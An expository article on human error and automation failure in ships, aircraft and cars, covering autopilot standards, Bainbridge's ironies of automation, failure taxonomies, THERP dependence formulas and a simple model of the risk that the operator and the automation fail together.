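# Human error and automation failure in ships, aircraft and cars

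## The operator, the controller and the ways each can fail

In a human-machine control system, a person and an automatic controller jointly control the movement of a vehicle or plant. Examples include merchant ships, airliners and cars that keep their own lane while the driver watches the road. The operator is the person who controls the system or supervises the automation, such as a pilot, a driver or a ship's watch officer. According to Feary and Roth (2014), in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, automation has made such systems safer on the whole, but it has also brought new ways for them to fail. Some of these failures begin with the machine and others with the person, and many occur only when both contribute.

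### A ship holding its course

Steering is a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing what the vehicle is doing, deciding on a correction and acting on it. Suppose the officer of the watch, who is in charge of the ship's bridge, orders a heading of 090 degrees, due east. A helmsman steering by hand reads 087 on the compass, judges how much rudder will bring the bow back, and turns the wheel. He watches the compass as the ship turns and eases the rudder before the heading reaches 090, because a heavy ship goes on turning for a while after the rudder returns to the centre. Wind and waves keep pushing the bow off, so he has to keep checking the compass and correcting.

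An autopilot runs the same loop without the helmsman. The compass sends its reading to a computer, which compares it with a preset heading, calculates a rudder angle and drives the steering gear. Under *Resolution MSC.64(67)* (1996), the performance standard from IMO, the United Nations shipping agency, an autopilot should hold the heading with as little rudder movement as possible. Its settings should be adjusted, by hand or automatically, for speed, weather and loading, and it should not respond to the ordinary yawing of a ship in waves. The standard is still current, since ISO (2019) wrote its test methods for equipment that conforms to it and confirmed those methods in 2024.

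| Task | Steering by hand | Steering by autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the heading | Officer | Officer |
| Read the compass and work out the rudder angle | Helmsman | Autopilot |
| Move the rudder | Helmsman | Autopilot |
| Watch for traffic, shallow water and drift | Officer and lookout | Officer and lookout |
| Notice that the steering has gone wrong | Helmsman and officer | Officer, with the help of alarms |
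| Steer when the autopilot cannot | Does not arise | Officer or helmsman |

Most of the difficulty is in the last two rows. IMO asks for an alarm that sounds when the ship strays too far from its preset heading, and for a single control that restores manual steering within three seconds, whatever has failed in the autopilot. SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, adds duties for the crew. According to shipinspection.eu's *What does SOLAS require regarding the use of steering gear at sea?*, an officer who uses the autopilot in heavy traffic, poor visibility or other hazardous conditions must be able to take manual control at once and have a qualified helmsperson ready to take over. A responsible officer must make or supervise every changeover.

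The heading alarm will not sound if the compass itself drifts, because the autopilot follows the false reading and keeps the measured heading matched to the preset one. IMO's remedy, a monitor that compares two independent compasses, applies only to ships that must carry two. Even when the heading is correct, a current can carry the ship sideways towards a shoal.

In supervisory control, automation does the continuous work while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. Engineers borrowed the term from management, where a supervisor gives instructions, receives reports and steps in when something goes wrong. Supervision therefore includes planning, setting up the equipment, monitoring it, diagnosing its faults and intervening. A takeover is the return of control from automation to a person. The three-second rule limits only the time taken to switch control, not the time an officer may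 need to understand why the ship is turning.

Most controllers also have several modes, which determine what job the automation does. In heading control, a ship's autopilot keeps the bow on a compass bearing. In track control, it follows a line over the ground and corrects for drift. An officer who believes the ship is in track control when it is in heading control will wait for a drift correction that the autopilot will not make. Acting as if the system were in one mode when it is in another is called a mode error. IMO requires a clear indication of which steering method is in use, and a ship has few modes to show. Aircraft have many, and their automation often switches between them by itself in complex conditions. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes mode confusion as common among pilots for this reason.

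### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Human error is an action or omission by an operator that departs from what the operator intended or what the situation required. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides human failures into slips, lapses, mistakes and violations. It treats violations separately because they are deliberate.

In a slip, a person intends the right action but carries it out wrongly. During the Second World War, pilots of the Boeing B-17 bomber sometimes retracted the landing gear when they meant to retract the wing flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis traced these slips to the two switches, which were identical, sat side by side and were used one after the other during the busiest part of the landing (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, *State of science*, 2021). He fixed a small rubber wheel to the landing gear control and a wedge to the flap control so that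 pilots could tell them apart by touch.

A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting to indicate at a road junction, an example from the Irish safety regulator HSA's *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*. In a mistake, the person does what he intended, but the intention is wrong. For example, a driver who meets ice for the first time may take a bend at his usual speed, applying a rule that has always worked on dry roads. A violation is a knowing departure from a rule, usually to get the job done. An officer commits a violation if he sends the lookout away from the bridge at night to finish some painting, even if he has good reasons.

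These kinds of failure need different remedies. Slips and lapses happen to skilled people doing familiar work, and HSE warns that training cannot eliminate them, though better design can make them rarer and less harmful. Training does help with mistakes. Violations are often a sign of a badly designed task or an unworkable rule, so discipline alone may not remove the cause.

Some researchers would stop using "human error" to explain accidents. Read and colleagues argue that accidents arise from interactions across a whole system, and that counting errors encourages people to see the human as an unreliable component. They cite the US road safety agency's attribution of 94% of crashes to drivers as an example of a figure used to justify replacing humans with automation. Such figures call for caution because the cause assigned depends on how far the investigator looks. When a B-17 ends up on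 its belly, what looks like pilot error becomes design error if the inquiry extends to how the aircraft was designed. The figures also leave out the crashes that drivers prevented. Categories of human error are still useful for describing what a person did, but they do not establish why the accident happened.

### Broken parts, ill-fitting rules and poor coordination

Automation failure is any case in which automation does not do what the operator needs. The everyday meaning is narrower and covers only broken equipment. Van Paassen and colleagues distinguish three basic kinds of automation failure.

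Automation can fail because a part breaks. If a sensor sticks, a motor seizes or the power supply fails, the automation stops or acts on false data. Most of these failures occur in sensors and actuators (the devices that move a rudder, a control surface or a brake). Faults in the calculation itself are rarer, but one occurred on Qantas flight 72 in 2008, when the electronics mislabelled some data and the software's checks missed the resulting errors because they were so brief.

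A rule can fail to fit the situation even when every part works as its designers intended. In January 2024, a door plug, a panel filling an unused exit, came out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. The loss of cabin pressure triggered a device that automatically opened the cockpit door, which swung into a lavatory door and blocked it. The designers had planned for the pressure loss but had not accounted for the lavatory door. Such gaps are hard to avoid in what engineers call an open system, one whose interactions with its surroundings nobody can fully define in advance. A car is an open system because it may encounter almost anything, unlike a lift, which serves the same few floors every day.

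The third kind is poor coordination with people. Some cars brake sharply for obstacles that do not exist, which is known as phantom braking. It often begins with a sensor, or with software that misreads a camera image. But the design relies on the driver to step in when the automation errs, and van Paassen and colleagues point out that the driver has no quick way to override the brakes. The driver also sees the road through the windscreen, while the automation may use radar, so the car's behaviour can baffle the driver even when it is correct.

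Phantom braking shows that one event can belong to more than one kind. Van Paassen and colleagues add a fourth class, systemic failure, in which automatic functions interfere with one another or share a faulty data source. They intend their scheme to complement an earlier one by Skraaning and Jamieson (2023), who sorted failures by their visible symptoms instead of their mechanism. A broken part resembles a human slip, since the system attempts the right action but does not complete it, and an ill-fitting rule resembles a human mistake.

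A definition of failure that covers only broken parts would miss many accidents. The world's commercial jet fleet had 75 fatal accidents between 2003 and 2012. Feary and Roth, using Boeing's figures, report that in most of them no major component failed and the aircraft's systems worked as designed. This does not mean that the pilots were to blame, since ill-fitting rules and poor coordination can also cause accidents when every component is intact.

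### Two senses of "complementary"

People and machines tend to fail at different things, so each can cover for the other. But the work that one gives up also affects how the other fails.

The idea of mutual cover owes much to *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), in which ten psychologists planned research on American air traffic control. They wanted a general way to divide work between people and machines, and summarized their view in a list of eleven abilities.

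| People do better | Machines do better |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
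| Reasoning inductively, from cases to general principles | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Some of this rested on measurement. In one experiment that Fitts cites, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds after seeing their instruments to begin levelling the aircraft, far longer than an autopilot would take. Other parts were closer to informed opinion, as the psychologists acknowledged. They suggested that people might cope with overload better than machines. They noted that automatic telephone exchanges had collapsed in disasters when, in the opinion of people who knew the work, switchboard operators could have put at least some calls through.

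The psychologists also warned that they could not foresee what machines would one day do, and much of the left-hand column, which lists what people did better, is now out of date. Instruments detect light and sound far too faint for human senses, and computers store and retrieve more than anyone can remember. Machine learning now does much of the work of pattern recognition and is itself a form of inductive reasoning, which no machine could perform in 1951. People have the strongest remaining claim to be better at improvisation and judgment, though AI has advanced in both. Machines are still better at the tasks in the right-hand column. In 1962 the list's editor described the exercise as trivial and somewhat misleading.

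For safety, however, the human operator should be compared with the controller actually installed in the vehicle, which may be far simpler than the best machine available. A basic heading control system, for example, cannot recognise a fishing boat. Van Paassen and colleagues give the example of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, of Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines aircraft. In both, software pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated an approaching stall, the loss of lift that follows when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle. The software only checked whether its triggering conditions were true. A person watching the signal would have seen it indicate a stall from the start of the flight, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally, and would have concluded that the sensor was wrong. But a person can cover for a machine only with the right information and enough time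 to use it. The real pilots' instruments did not show the signal, and the pilots had a mass of other alarms to deal with.

Automation that removes the small errors of hand steering can also remove the officer's early warning of a fault. If a steering fault built up slowly, a helmsman would notice that he needed more and more rudder to hold the same heading. An autopilot can apply the extra rudder without alerting anyone until it has no more to apply. The officer then takes over a ship that is already hard to steer, with no feel for how it got that way.

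Fitts and his co-authors described much of this in 1951. They observed that nobody can make intelligent decisions in an emergency without having understood the situation for some time beforehand, and that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose some skill in flying by hand. They also considered monitoring one of the worst jobs to give a person who has to stay alert, though they offered this as a hypothesis that needed testing in real workplaces, and the foreword to their report anticipated disagreement with it. They recommended that machines monitor people instead, with equipment that would stop a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge turned similar worries into a general argument about automation.

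Designers who rely on the operator and the automation to cover for each other usually assume that when one fails, the other will work as well as before. HSE cautions companies against assuming that an operator will always be present, detect a problem and act at once. If automation has made the operator less watchful or less practised, the two are prone to dependent failures, meaning that they fail together more often than they would by chance. It is also a mistake to discount the operator. Feary and Roth describe how, after the 2011 tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima nuclear plant and the prepared procedures no longer applied, operators used car batteries to restore sensors, which no automatic system on the site had a rule for doing. The evidence from ships, aircraft and cars therefore has to show when pairing a person with a machine reduces risk and when it adds to it.

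## Theories of why automation changes human error

Automation removes some human errors and creates the conditions for others. The best-known explanation comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial process plants but includes some examples from aircraft. Her ironies are measures that produce the opposite of what one would expect. According to Strauch (2017), the finding that operators had made errors in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania led managers, designers and regulators to call for removing operators from such systems. Bainbridge argued that trying to remove operators by automating their work leaves them with a harder job.

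### Bainbridge's argument, step by step

The argument begins with designers who regard operators as unreliable and so automate every task they can. The designers' own errors then become part of the system, and operators keep whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose these leftover tasks because people do them well or because they fit together as a job. The tasks are usually to watch the automation and, when it goes wrong, to take over or call someone more experienced.

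Taking over from automation requires manual skill, which fades without practice. A practised operator knows how a plant will respond, so he can move it to a new setting with a few well-timed actions. Someone out of practice has to act, wait for the result and correct, and he may make the plant swing to either side of the target. He also has trouble telling whether a fault or his own correction caused an odd response. A ship's officer who rarely steers by hand would face the same doubt if the bow swung past the ordered heading.

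Diagnosing a fault requires knowledge of how the system works, and people retain this knowledge by using it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. While they are in control, they continuously update this understanding, which includes their predictions and plans as well as the readings. If they have only been watching, they are out of the loop and have to build that understanding after the alarm sounds.

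Monitoring an automated system is difficult because people cannot attend for long to a display on which almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. When a computer makes decisions, the operator cannot check each one as it comes, because companies install such computers to work faster than a person and take more into account. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

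Automation usually returns control to operators because something is wrong, and they have to take unusual actions, often quickly. Bainbridge concluded that operators then need more skill and a lighter workload than average, although their job has given them less practice and the fault gives them more to do. The most successful automation may therefore require the most training, since it gives operators the fewest chances to practise.

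Some of these steps are empirical claims, which evidence could disprove, while others follow from the reasons for automating.

| Step | Kind of claim | Support that Bainbridge gave |
|---|---|---|
| Designers automate what they can and leave the rest | Empirical | General observation |
| Manual skill fades without use | Empirical | Studies comparing inexperienced and experienced process operators |
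| Knowledge of the system fades without use | Empirical | An appeal to how people forget subjects they studied at school |
| A monitor lacks a current picture of the process | Empirical | Manual operators' habit of arriving 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the plant |
| Nobody can watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour | Empirical | Laboratory studies of vigilance, published in 1950 |
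| A person cannot check a faster computer decision by decision | Logical | The reason for installing the computer |
| Takeover comes when the work is hardest | Mostly logical | The fact that a fault usually prompts the takeover |

Several of the empirical steps had little support. The studies of process operators showed the value of skill by comparing novices with experts. They did not follow experts through years of monitoring, so they did not show how fast skill fades. Strauch cites a more direct test by Wickens and Kessel, in which people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one.

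Bainbridge also reported results that complicate her argument. Ephrath and Young found that people performed better with manual control when they had a single loop to manage, but better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had much more to do. In another study, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal external conditions, such as bad weather, but more deeply during emergencies with the aircraft itself, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think. Her argument therefore implies a trade-off, not that automation always makes operators worse. Later researchers developed this trade-off into the lumberjack effect, the hypothesis that more automation improves performance in routine operation but worsens it when the automation fails.

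The argument also applies differently to different vehicles. Bainbridge thought operators could intervene manually if the process could safely wait several minutes while they worked out what was happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. She thought nobody should build the system if engineers could not provide that response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. A ship's crew in open water may have those minutes. An aircraft cannot simply shut down in flight. A car can usually stop, but at 110 kilometres per hour it covers about 150 metres in five seconds.

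### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Bainbridge was mostly concerned with operators who have to work with whatever automation they are given. Many operators can choose whether to switch it on, and Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley put that choice at the centre of their 1997 paper *Humans and Automation*. They defined four terms:

- **Use** is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off.
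- **Misuse** is relying on automation too much, for example by failing to check an autopilot that needs checking.
- **Disuse** is neglecting automation that would help, often because it has given false alarms.
- **Abuse** is automating a task without due regard for the effect on the people who will work with it. Designers and managers commit it, not operators.

Abuse covers the first step of Bainbridge's argument, and it can lead to misuse or disuse. If a car often brakes for obstacles that do not exist, its driver may turn automatic braking off and lose its protection when a child runs into the road. If lane keeping works for months without a fault, the same driver may start reading messages at the wheel. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift when no managers were present. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people,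 though an outsider might call it disuse. Manual control would also have kept the operators in practice.

People sometimes rely on automation less when they are busier. Bainbridge quotes a study in which operators let a computer assign most tasks when their workload was light, but overrode it much more often when their workload was heavy.

The four terms describe what happens but do not predict it. Riley had separately proposed a theory of the factors that lead people to rely on automation, including trust, workload and risk. His 1996 diagram of the theory, listed among the figures in a MITRE report (2021), uses solid arrows for relationships that evidence supported and dotted arrows for those that experiments had not confirmed. Calling reliance "misuse" also requires a standard for how much checking would have been enough. Without one, any accident can make the reliance that preceded it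 look excessive.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, whose work strongly influenced Bainbridge, distinguished three levels at which people control their actions. At the skill level, a person carries out learned movements quickly and without conscious thought, as a helmsman does when he eases the rudder before the ship reaches its heading. At the rule level, he recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, as when an officer sees another power-driven ship crossing from the starboard side and knows that he must give way. At the knowledge level, no learned pattern or rule fits, so he has to work out what is happening and plan a response. An officer has to do this if the compass shows a steady heading but the ship is approaching a shoal that should lie well off to one side.

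The psychologist James Reason used these levels in 1990 to classify human error. As Read and colleagues summarize his scheme, slips and lapses occur at the skill level and usually involve attention, while mistakes occur at the rule and knowledge levels. A rule-based mistake applies a good rule in the wrong situation or a bad rule. A driver who takes an icy bend at his usual speed makes this kind of mistake. A knowledge-based mistake comes from an incomplete or inaccurate understanding, or from biased reasoning. People can also err by working at the wrong level, for example by following a familiar checklist when the situation calls for a new diagnosis.

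The boundaries between the levels are partly a matter of convention. Rasmussen placed failures to recall a procedure at the rule level, but Reason later placed memory lapses at the skill level.

These levels help explain why takeover is so hard. Continuous control and fixed rules are the easiest to automate, so more of the operator's remaining work is at the knowledge level, which is slow and depends on understanding the current situation. The levels also compete for attention, so an officer who is out of practice at steering has to concentrate on the wheel and has less attention left for working out why the ship is off course.

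### The same levels applied to machines

In 2024, van Paassen and colleagues applied Rasmussen's levels to the automation itself. Continuous control, such as holding a heading, corresponds to the skill level, and starting an action when certain conditions hold corresponds to the rule level. They saw no equivalent of the knowledge level, which would require a machine to maintain a model of its situation, compare it with its goals and work out a plan. They noted that even descriptions of advanced self-driving systems did not show this. Designers had done the reasoning in advance, and operators had to do the rest during operation.

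That claim no longer holds for some newer driving systems. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, a driving model published in 2025, generates a written explanation of what matters in a scene along with a planned path. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described in December 2025 a system that combines fast processing of sensor data with a slower model for interpreting rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. A plausible explanation does not prove that the stated reasons determined the path. Most cars on the road also have much simpler automation.

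Flight controls have changed less. When Boeing revised the 737 MAX software behind two fatal crashes, it added conditions for activation, including agreement between two sensors, so the software still works by rules. Garmin's Autoland can land some small aircraft when the pilot is incapacitated. It chooses an airport based on weather, fuel, runway length and other factors that its designers selected in advance.

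Van Paassen and colleagues call a broken part a basic failure, which belongs to the skill level, and an ill-fitting rule a design-induced failure, which belongs to the rule level. Their other two classes, coordination failure and systemic failure, concern relations among people and several automatic functions, and correspond less closely to the levels.

Van Paassen and colleagues judge success by whether operators can really control the outcome and achieve their goals. They allow exceptions where the stakes are low, or where the automation is very reliable and works in predictable surroundings. The computers that manage an airliner's engines are one exception, because direct manual control would not make the flight safer.

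Skraaning and Jamieson, whose research includes experiments in simulated nuclear control rooms, built their taxonomy for a different purpose. They wanted experiments to include the kinds of failure that operators meet in real work, instead of just a sudden loss of automation. Their taxonomy has three categories of problem that automation creates for people, plus a separate category for human and organizational problems:

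- An **elementary automation failure** is the isolated loss of a component or function, as when an autopilot loses power.
- A **systemic automation failure** comes from the interplay of equipment, logic and functions. The automation may operate outside the conditions for which its designers intended it, or continue towards its goal after a component fault that it has not detected.
- A **human-automation interaction breakdown** occurs when the design leaves operators unable to understand or direct the automation, for example because a mode is hidden.
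- **Human and organizational slips and misconceptions** include switching automation off by accident and operating it without adequate training.

### One drifting compass under both schemes

Suppose a ship is heading due east at 10 knots on autopilot when its compass starts to read too high, with the error growing by 1.5 degrees every hour. To keep the reading at 090, the autopilot lets the bow turn slowly toward the north. After two hours the ship is pointing at 087 and is about half a nautical mile north of its intended line. The display still shows 090, and the heading alarm has not sounded. The two schemes classify the parts of this example as follows.

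| What happens | Van Paassen and colleagues | Skraaning and Jamieson |
|---|---|---|
| The compass reading drifts | Basic | Systemic |
| The autopilot follows the false reading and the alarm stays silent | Design-induced | Systemic |
| The officer's display gives no sign that the reading is invalid | Coordination | Interaction breakdown |
| The radar and electronic chart use the same false heading | Systemic | Systemic |
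| The officer does not check the ship's position because his training was poor | Outside the scheme | Human and organizational |

The schemes disagree about the original fault. Van Paassen and colleagues would start with the sensor, because they ask how the automation went wrong. A designer can then use their classes to find where he could have contained the fault. He could add a second compass, compare the two, show the officer when they disagree, or give the radar its own source of heading.

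Skraaning and Jamieson classify a faulty sensor as a systemic failure because the rest of the automation keeps working with bad data. Cutting an autopilot's power would therefore be a poor test of how officers deal with a drifting compass, because the power cut would be obvious, while a drifting compass leaves every instrument looking normal. Estimating the risk would also require knowing how often compasses drift and how often officers notice, and neither scheme includes those figures.

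### The dispute over what counts as an automation failure

The journal that published Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy invited responses to it and received fifteen. Much of the disagreement was about where to draw the boundary of the system. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, asked whether the system includes people and organizations, and who decides whether it has met expectations. She warned that labels affect who gets the blame. "Automation failure" directs an inquiry towards the technology and how its makers tested it, while "human performance challenges" directs it towards operators and their training. Either label can draw attention away from the company or the regulator.

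Chiou would let one event have several labels. Inadequate training, for example, may look like an organizational failing, but the operators might have needed less training if the interface had been easier to learn. Overlapping labels could get everyone responsible for part of the problem to work on it together. She also thought an imperfect taxonomy would be useful as a list of known problems for people who test new systems.

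In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke objected to treating human slips as a separate category. A driver may misunderstand a car's automation because of a name like Tesla's Autopilot, or because software updates have outpaced the driver's training. The resulting error is partly a product of the automation. Cooke would study how a whole system of people and machines responds to a failure, rather than one operator and one device in isolation.

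An experiment by Demir and colleagues shows how expectations affect people's response to automation failure. Teams of three used a simulated remotely piloted aircraft to photograph targets. One member, secretly working with the experimenters, played an autonomous teammate and made scripted errors, such as misunderstanding messages. At other times, displays lost location information, and the teams got round this by passing the missing information to one another. When the supposed autonomous teammate failed, only persistently repeating the request worked, and many teams gave up and moved on to the next target. Some participants doubted their own correct judgment and assumed that they were at fault, because they thought the artificial intelligence should have known the task better than they did.

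In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, Mumaw (2024) argued that human factors specialists should concentrate on the interface. Whether the automation has failed or is working as designed, the interface should show pilots what it is doing and aiming for, what its limits are, whether its data are valid and how to intervene. On the ship with the drifting compass, the missing information is whether the data are valid. A better display could show this only if the ship had another source of heading or position to compare, so the remedy would involve sensors as well as the display.

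In their rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson agreed that they should have included failures of design foresight from the start. They revised the taxonomy and reworded some entries to make it harder to blame operators. But they kept human and organizational slips separate from automation failure, arguing that if the term covered every bad outcome involving automation, researchers could no longer turn it into a specific experiment. Existing experiments were already narrow. In another commentary, Kanaan and Donmez reviewed studies of automated driving and found only two that used systemic failures. Skraaning and Jamieson also rejected Mumaw's focus on interfaces as too reactive, since it leaves aside how automation fails in the first place.

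Much of this dispute comes from differences in purpose. Distinct categories help experimenters, who need to know exactly which failure each participant faced. Investigators and safety managers have to find everyone who could have prevented the harm, so overlapping labels suit them better.

### The case for and against "human error"

The term "human error" raises the same problem of blame. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and a leading critic of the term, argues that it does not explain an accident, because the error itself needs explaining. If investigators report that the officer on the ship with the drifting compass failed to check his position, they have described a symptom and still have to find out whether he was dealing with traffic, whether his equipment made the check awkward, and whether years of accurate headings had made it seem pointless.

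Read and colleagues also cite Hollnagel and Amalberti's criticism that people use "human error" in three ways. Some use it for the cause of an accident, which tends to end the investigation too soon. Others use it for the action itself, which requires a standard of correct action that fits what the person knew at the time. Others use it for the harm, as when a hospital counts every injury from treatment as a medical error. Knowing the outcome makes these problems worse, because a chain of events can look predictable afterwards even if the people involved could not have predicted it.

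Critics also object that trying to eliminate error can eliminate useful behaviour. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, distinguish work as designers imagine it from work as people do it. The two always differ, and people adjust what they do to make up for the difference. When hospitals introduced a new system for monitoring patients during heart surgery, for example, staff had to devise an elaborate set-up routine before each operation so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that most systems work because of such adjustments, and that breaking a rule can be safer than following it in a situation nobody foresaw.

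They also reject what they call the substitution principle, the assumption that a machine can replace a person in one task and leave everything else unchanged. Bainbridge's argument shows why that assumption is wrong.

Hollnagel and Dekker's examples show that human variability can prevent accidents, but not how often it prevents them compared with how often it causes them. Successful adjustments seldom leave a record. They want to keep variability within acceptable limits, but setting those limits requires a way to tell helpful variation from harmful variation before the outcome is known.

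Read and colleagues share much of the criticism of error as a concept, but they credit models of human error with helping people learn from near misses, improve interfaces and build systems that tolerate errors. The term "error" can also reduce unfair blame, since it separates unintended actions from deliberate violations. It need not imply that operators should never err. Read and colleagues quote a researcher who observed in 1973 that skilled operators are effective more because they are good at correcting errors than because they avoid them.

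Design teams can apply the concept of human error before any accident has happened, when there is nobody to blame. In the SHERPA method, an analyst breaks a job into small tasks, identifies credible errors in each, rates their likelihood and severity, and proposes remedies. For an officer on watch, the analyst might list "does not compare heading with position" and recommend an alarm that sounds when the ship's track departs from its planned line. The most cited error method in Read and colleagues' review is CREAM, which Hollnagel published in 1998, fifteen years after he questioned whether human error exists as a phenomenon.

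These methods are weaker when analysts use them to calculate the probability of an error. Read and colleagues report doubts about the accuracy of such estimates and about the reliability and validity of the methods in general. Embrey, who devised SHERPA, and Stanton, who helped develop a similar method for cockpits, advise using them to find possible errors and remedies rather than to calculate how likely the errors are.

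## The probability that operator and automation fail together

Estimating how often a person will make a particular error is hard. When a second safeguard is there to catch the error, an analyst also has to know how the two failures are related. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin, 2026) gives a simplified example in which a task goes wrong 5% of the time and recovery fails 5% of the time, so the task ends in failure only 0.25% of the time, or once in 400 attempts. The paper links this to the "Swiss cheese" model, which pictures safeguards as slices with holes in them. An accident happens only when the holes line up, so adding slices should make accidents rarer.

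### When multiplication works

The calculation is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The general rule for two failures is:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

Two failures are independent if the second is equally likely whether or not the first has happened. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin base their second 5% on the observation that recovery can be as successful as the original performance. Using the same figure for recovery assumes that the two failures are independent, but whatever caused the first might also cause the second.

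Their main case, robots that handle radioactive waste inside a glovebox, shows how that could happen. A glovebox is a sealed container with small and often clouded windows, and the poor view hampers both the cameras and the human operators. Suppose the view is clear 90% of the time and bad 10% of the time, and the robot and the operator each fail 1% of the time when it is clear and 41% of the time when it is bad. Each then fails 5% of the time overall. Even if neither affects the other, they fail together about 1.7% of the time, nearly seven times the 0.25% that comes from multiplying their overall failure rates. Almost all of these double failures happen when the view is bad.

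### THERP's formulas for dependence

The best-known formulas for dependent failures come from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann set out in 1983 in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. The formulas apply to successive human tasks, so using them for a person and a machine is an analogy. An analyst starts with *k*, the probability of failing the second task on its own, then chooses one of five levels of dependence and calculates the probability of failing the second task after failing the first. If each failure has a 5% probability on its own, the results are as follows.

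| Dependence | Formula for the second failure | Second failure, given the first | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 5% | 0.25% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 9.75% | 0.49% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 18.6% | 0.93% |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 52.5% | 2.6% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5% |

Under complete dependence, the second safeguard always fails when the first does, so it adds no protection. The assumed level of dependence matters even more when failures are rare. If each of two failures has a probability of 0.1%, independence implies that both happen once in a million attempts, while low dependence implies about 51 times in a million. A designer who wrongly assumes that two very reliable safeguards are independent can therefore greatly underestimate how often both will fail.

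Swain and Guttmann advised analysts to assume more dependence when tasks are close together in time or space, serve related functions or involve people with similar training. They also estimated dependence directly for a technician who sets up test equipment and uses it to calibrate three instruments. If he got each one wrong independently 1% of the time, he would get all three wrong once in a million attempts. But a faulty set-up, which they also gave a 1% chance, would throw off all three. They judged that he would become suspicious nine times out of ten when the second instrument also needed adjusting, so he would get all three wrong once in 1,000 attempts.

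The formulas rest on expert judgment rather than measurement. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that they all have the form *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*, where *a* is a weight between 0 and 1. THERP sets *a* at 5% for low dependence, 14.3% for moderate and 50% for high. Swain and Guttmann rejected other spacings because the resulting probabilities seemed implausibly low or high. They wanted others to revise the values as data became available, but according to Yang and Park, analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

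Yang and Park made a first attempt to measure the weights with students who operated a simplified nuclear plant simulator. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%. But each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and Yang and Park had to assume that *k* was 0.1%. If students would fail the second action 10% of the time anyway, the lowest estimate drops from 20% to about 11%. Professional operators made too few errors on the simulator to provide a comparison. Data are scarce across the field, and Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* that it still relies partly on expert judgment.

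Researchers also disagree about where dependence comes from. Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, argues that people make several errors together because conditions such as stress or lack of time affect all their tasks, not because one error in itself leads to another. In a newer method from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, analysts examine how the first failure changes the context for the next action. Both ideas apply to vehicles. Low sun can blind a car's camera and its driver at once, and a ship's autopilot that hides a growing steering fault leaves the officer with a harder task.

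Dependence can also make joint failure less likely. An autopilot that shuts down with a loud alarm may make the officer more careful than usual, and so less likely to make an error. THERP leaves out this negative dependence because Swain and Guttmann thought it rare in nuclear plants. It also links one failed task to the next, so it is a poor fit for an operator who has grown less watchful over months without a failure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a 2026 paper about software that AI helps to write, test and defend, treats a person's independence from a machine as a property of the pair that declines with exposure. If that is right, an operator's error rate on his first day with the automation is a poor guide to his rate a year later.

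### When the operator adds risk

A simple model can allow for this change, and also for the chance that the operator interferes when nothing is wrong. For any one occasion, such as an hour of driving, let:

- *p* be the probability that the automation fails;
- *m* be the probability that the operator misses the failure, given that it has happened;
- *w* be the probability that the operator wrongly overrides the automation, given that it is working.

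Harm can come about in two ways. The automation may fail and the operator miss it, with probability *pm*, or the automation may work and the operator wrongly override it, with probability (1 − *p*)*w*. Only one of these can happen on a given occasion, so the total risk is their sum:

Risk = *pm* + (1 − *p*)*w*

Because *m* refers only to occasions when the automation has failed, the model does not require the operator's and the automation's failures to be independent. It treats a failure as harmless once the operator notices it, although in practice he may notice too late. The numbers in the rest of this section are illustrative unless a source is given.

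Suppose the automation fails on 1% of occasions and the operator misses 10% of the failures. In 10,000 occasions there are 100 failures, and the operator misses 10. Engineers then improve the automation so that it fails on only 0.1% of occasions, but the operator gets used to it working and now misses 50% of the failures. In 10,000 occasions there are now 10 failures, and the operator misses five. The automation fails a tenth as often, but the number of missed failures has only halved.

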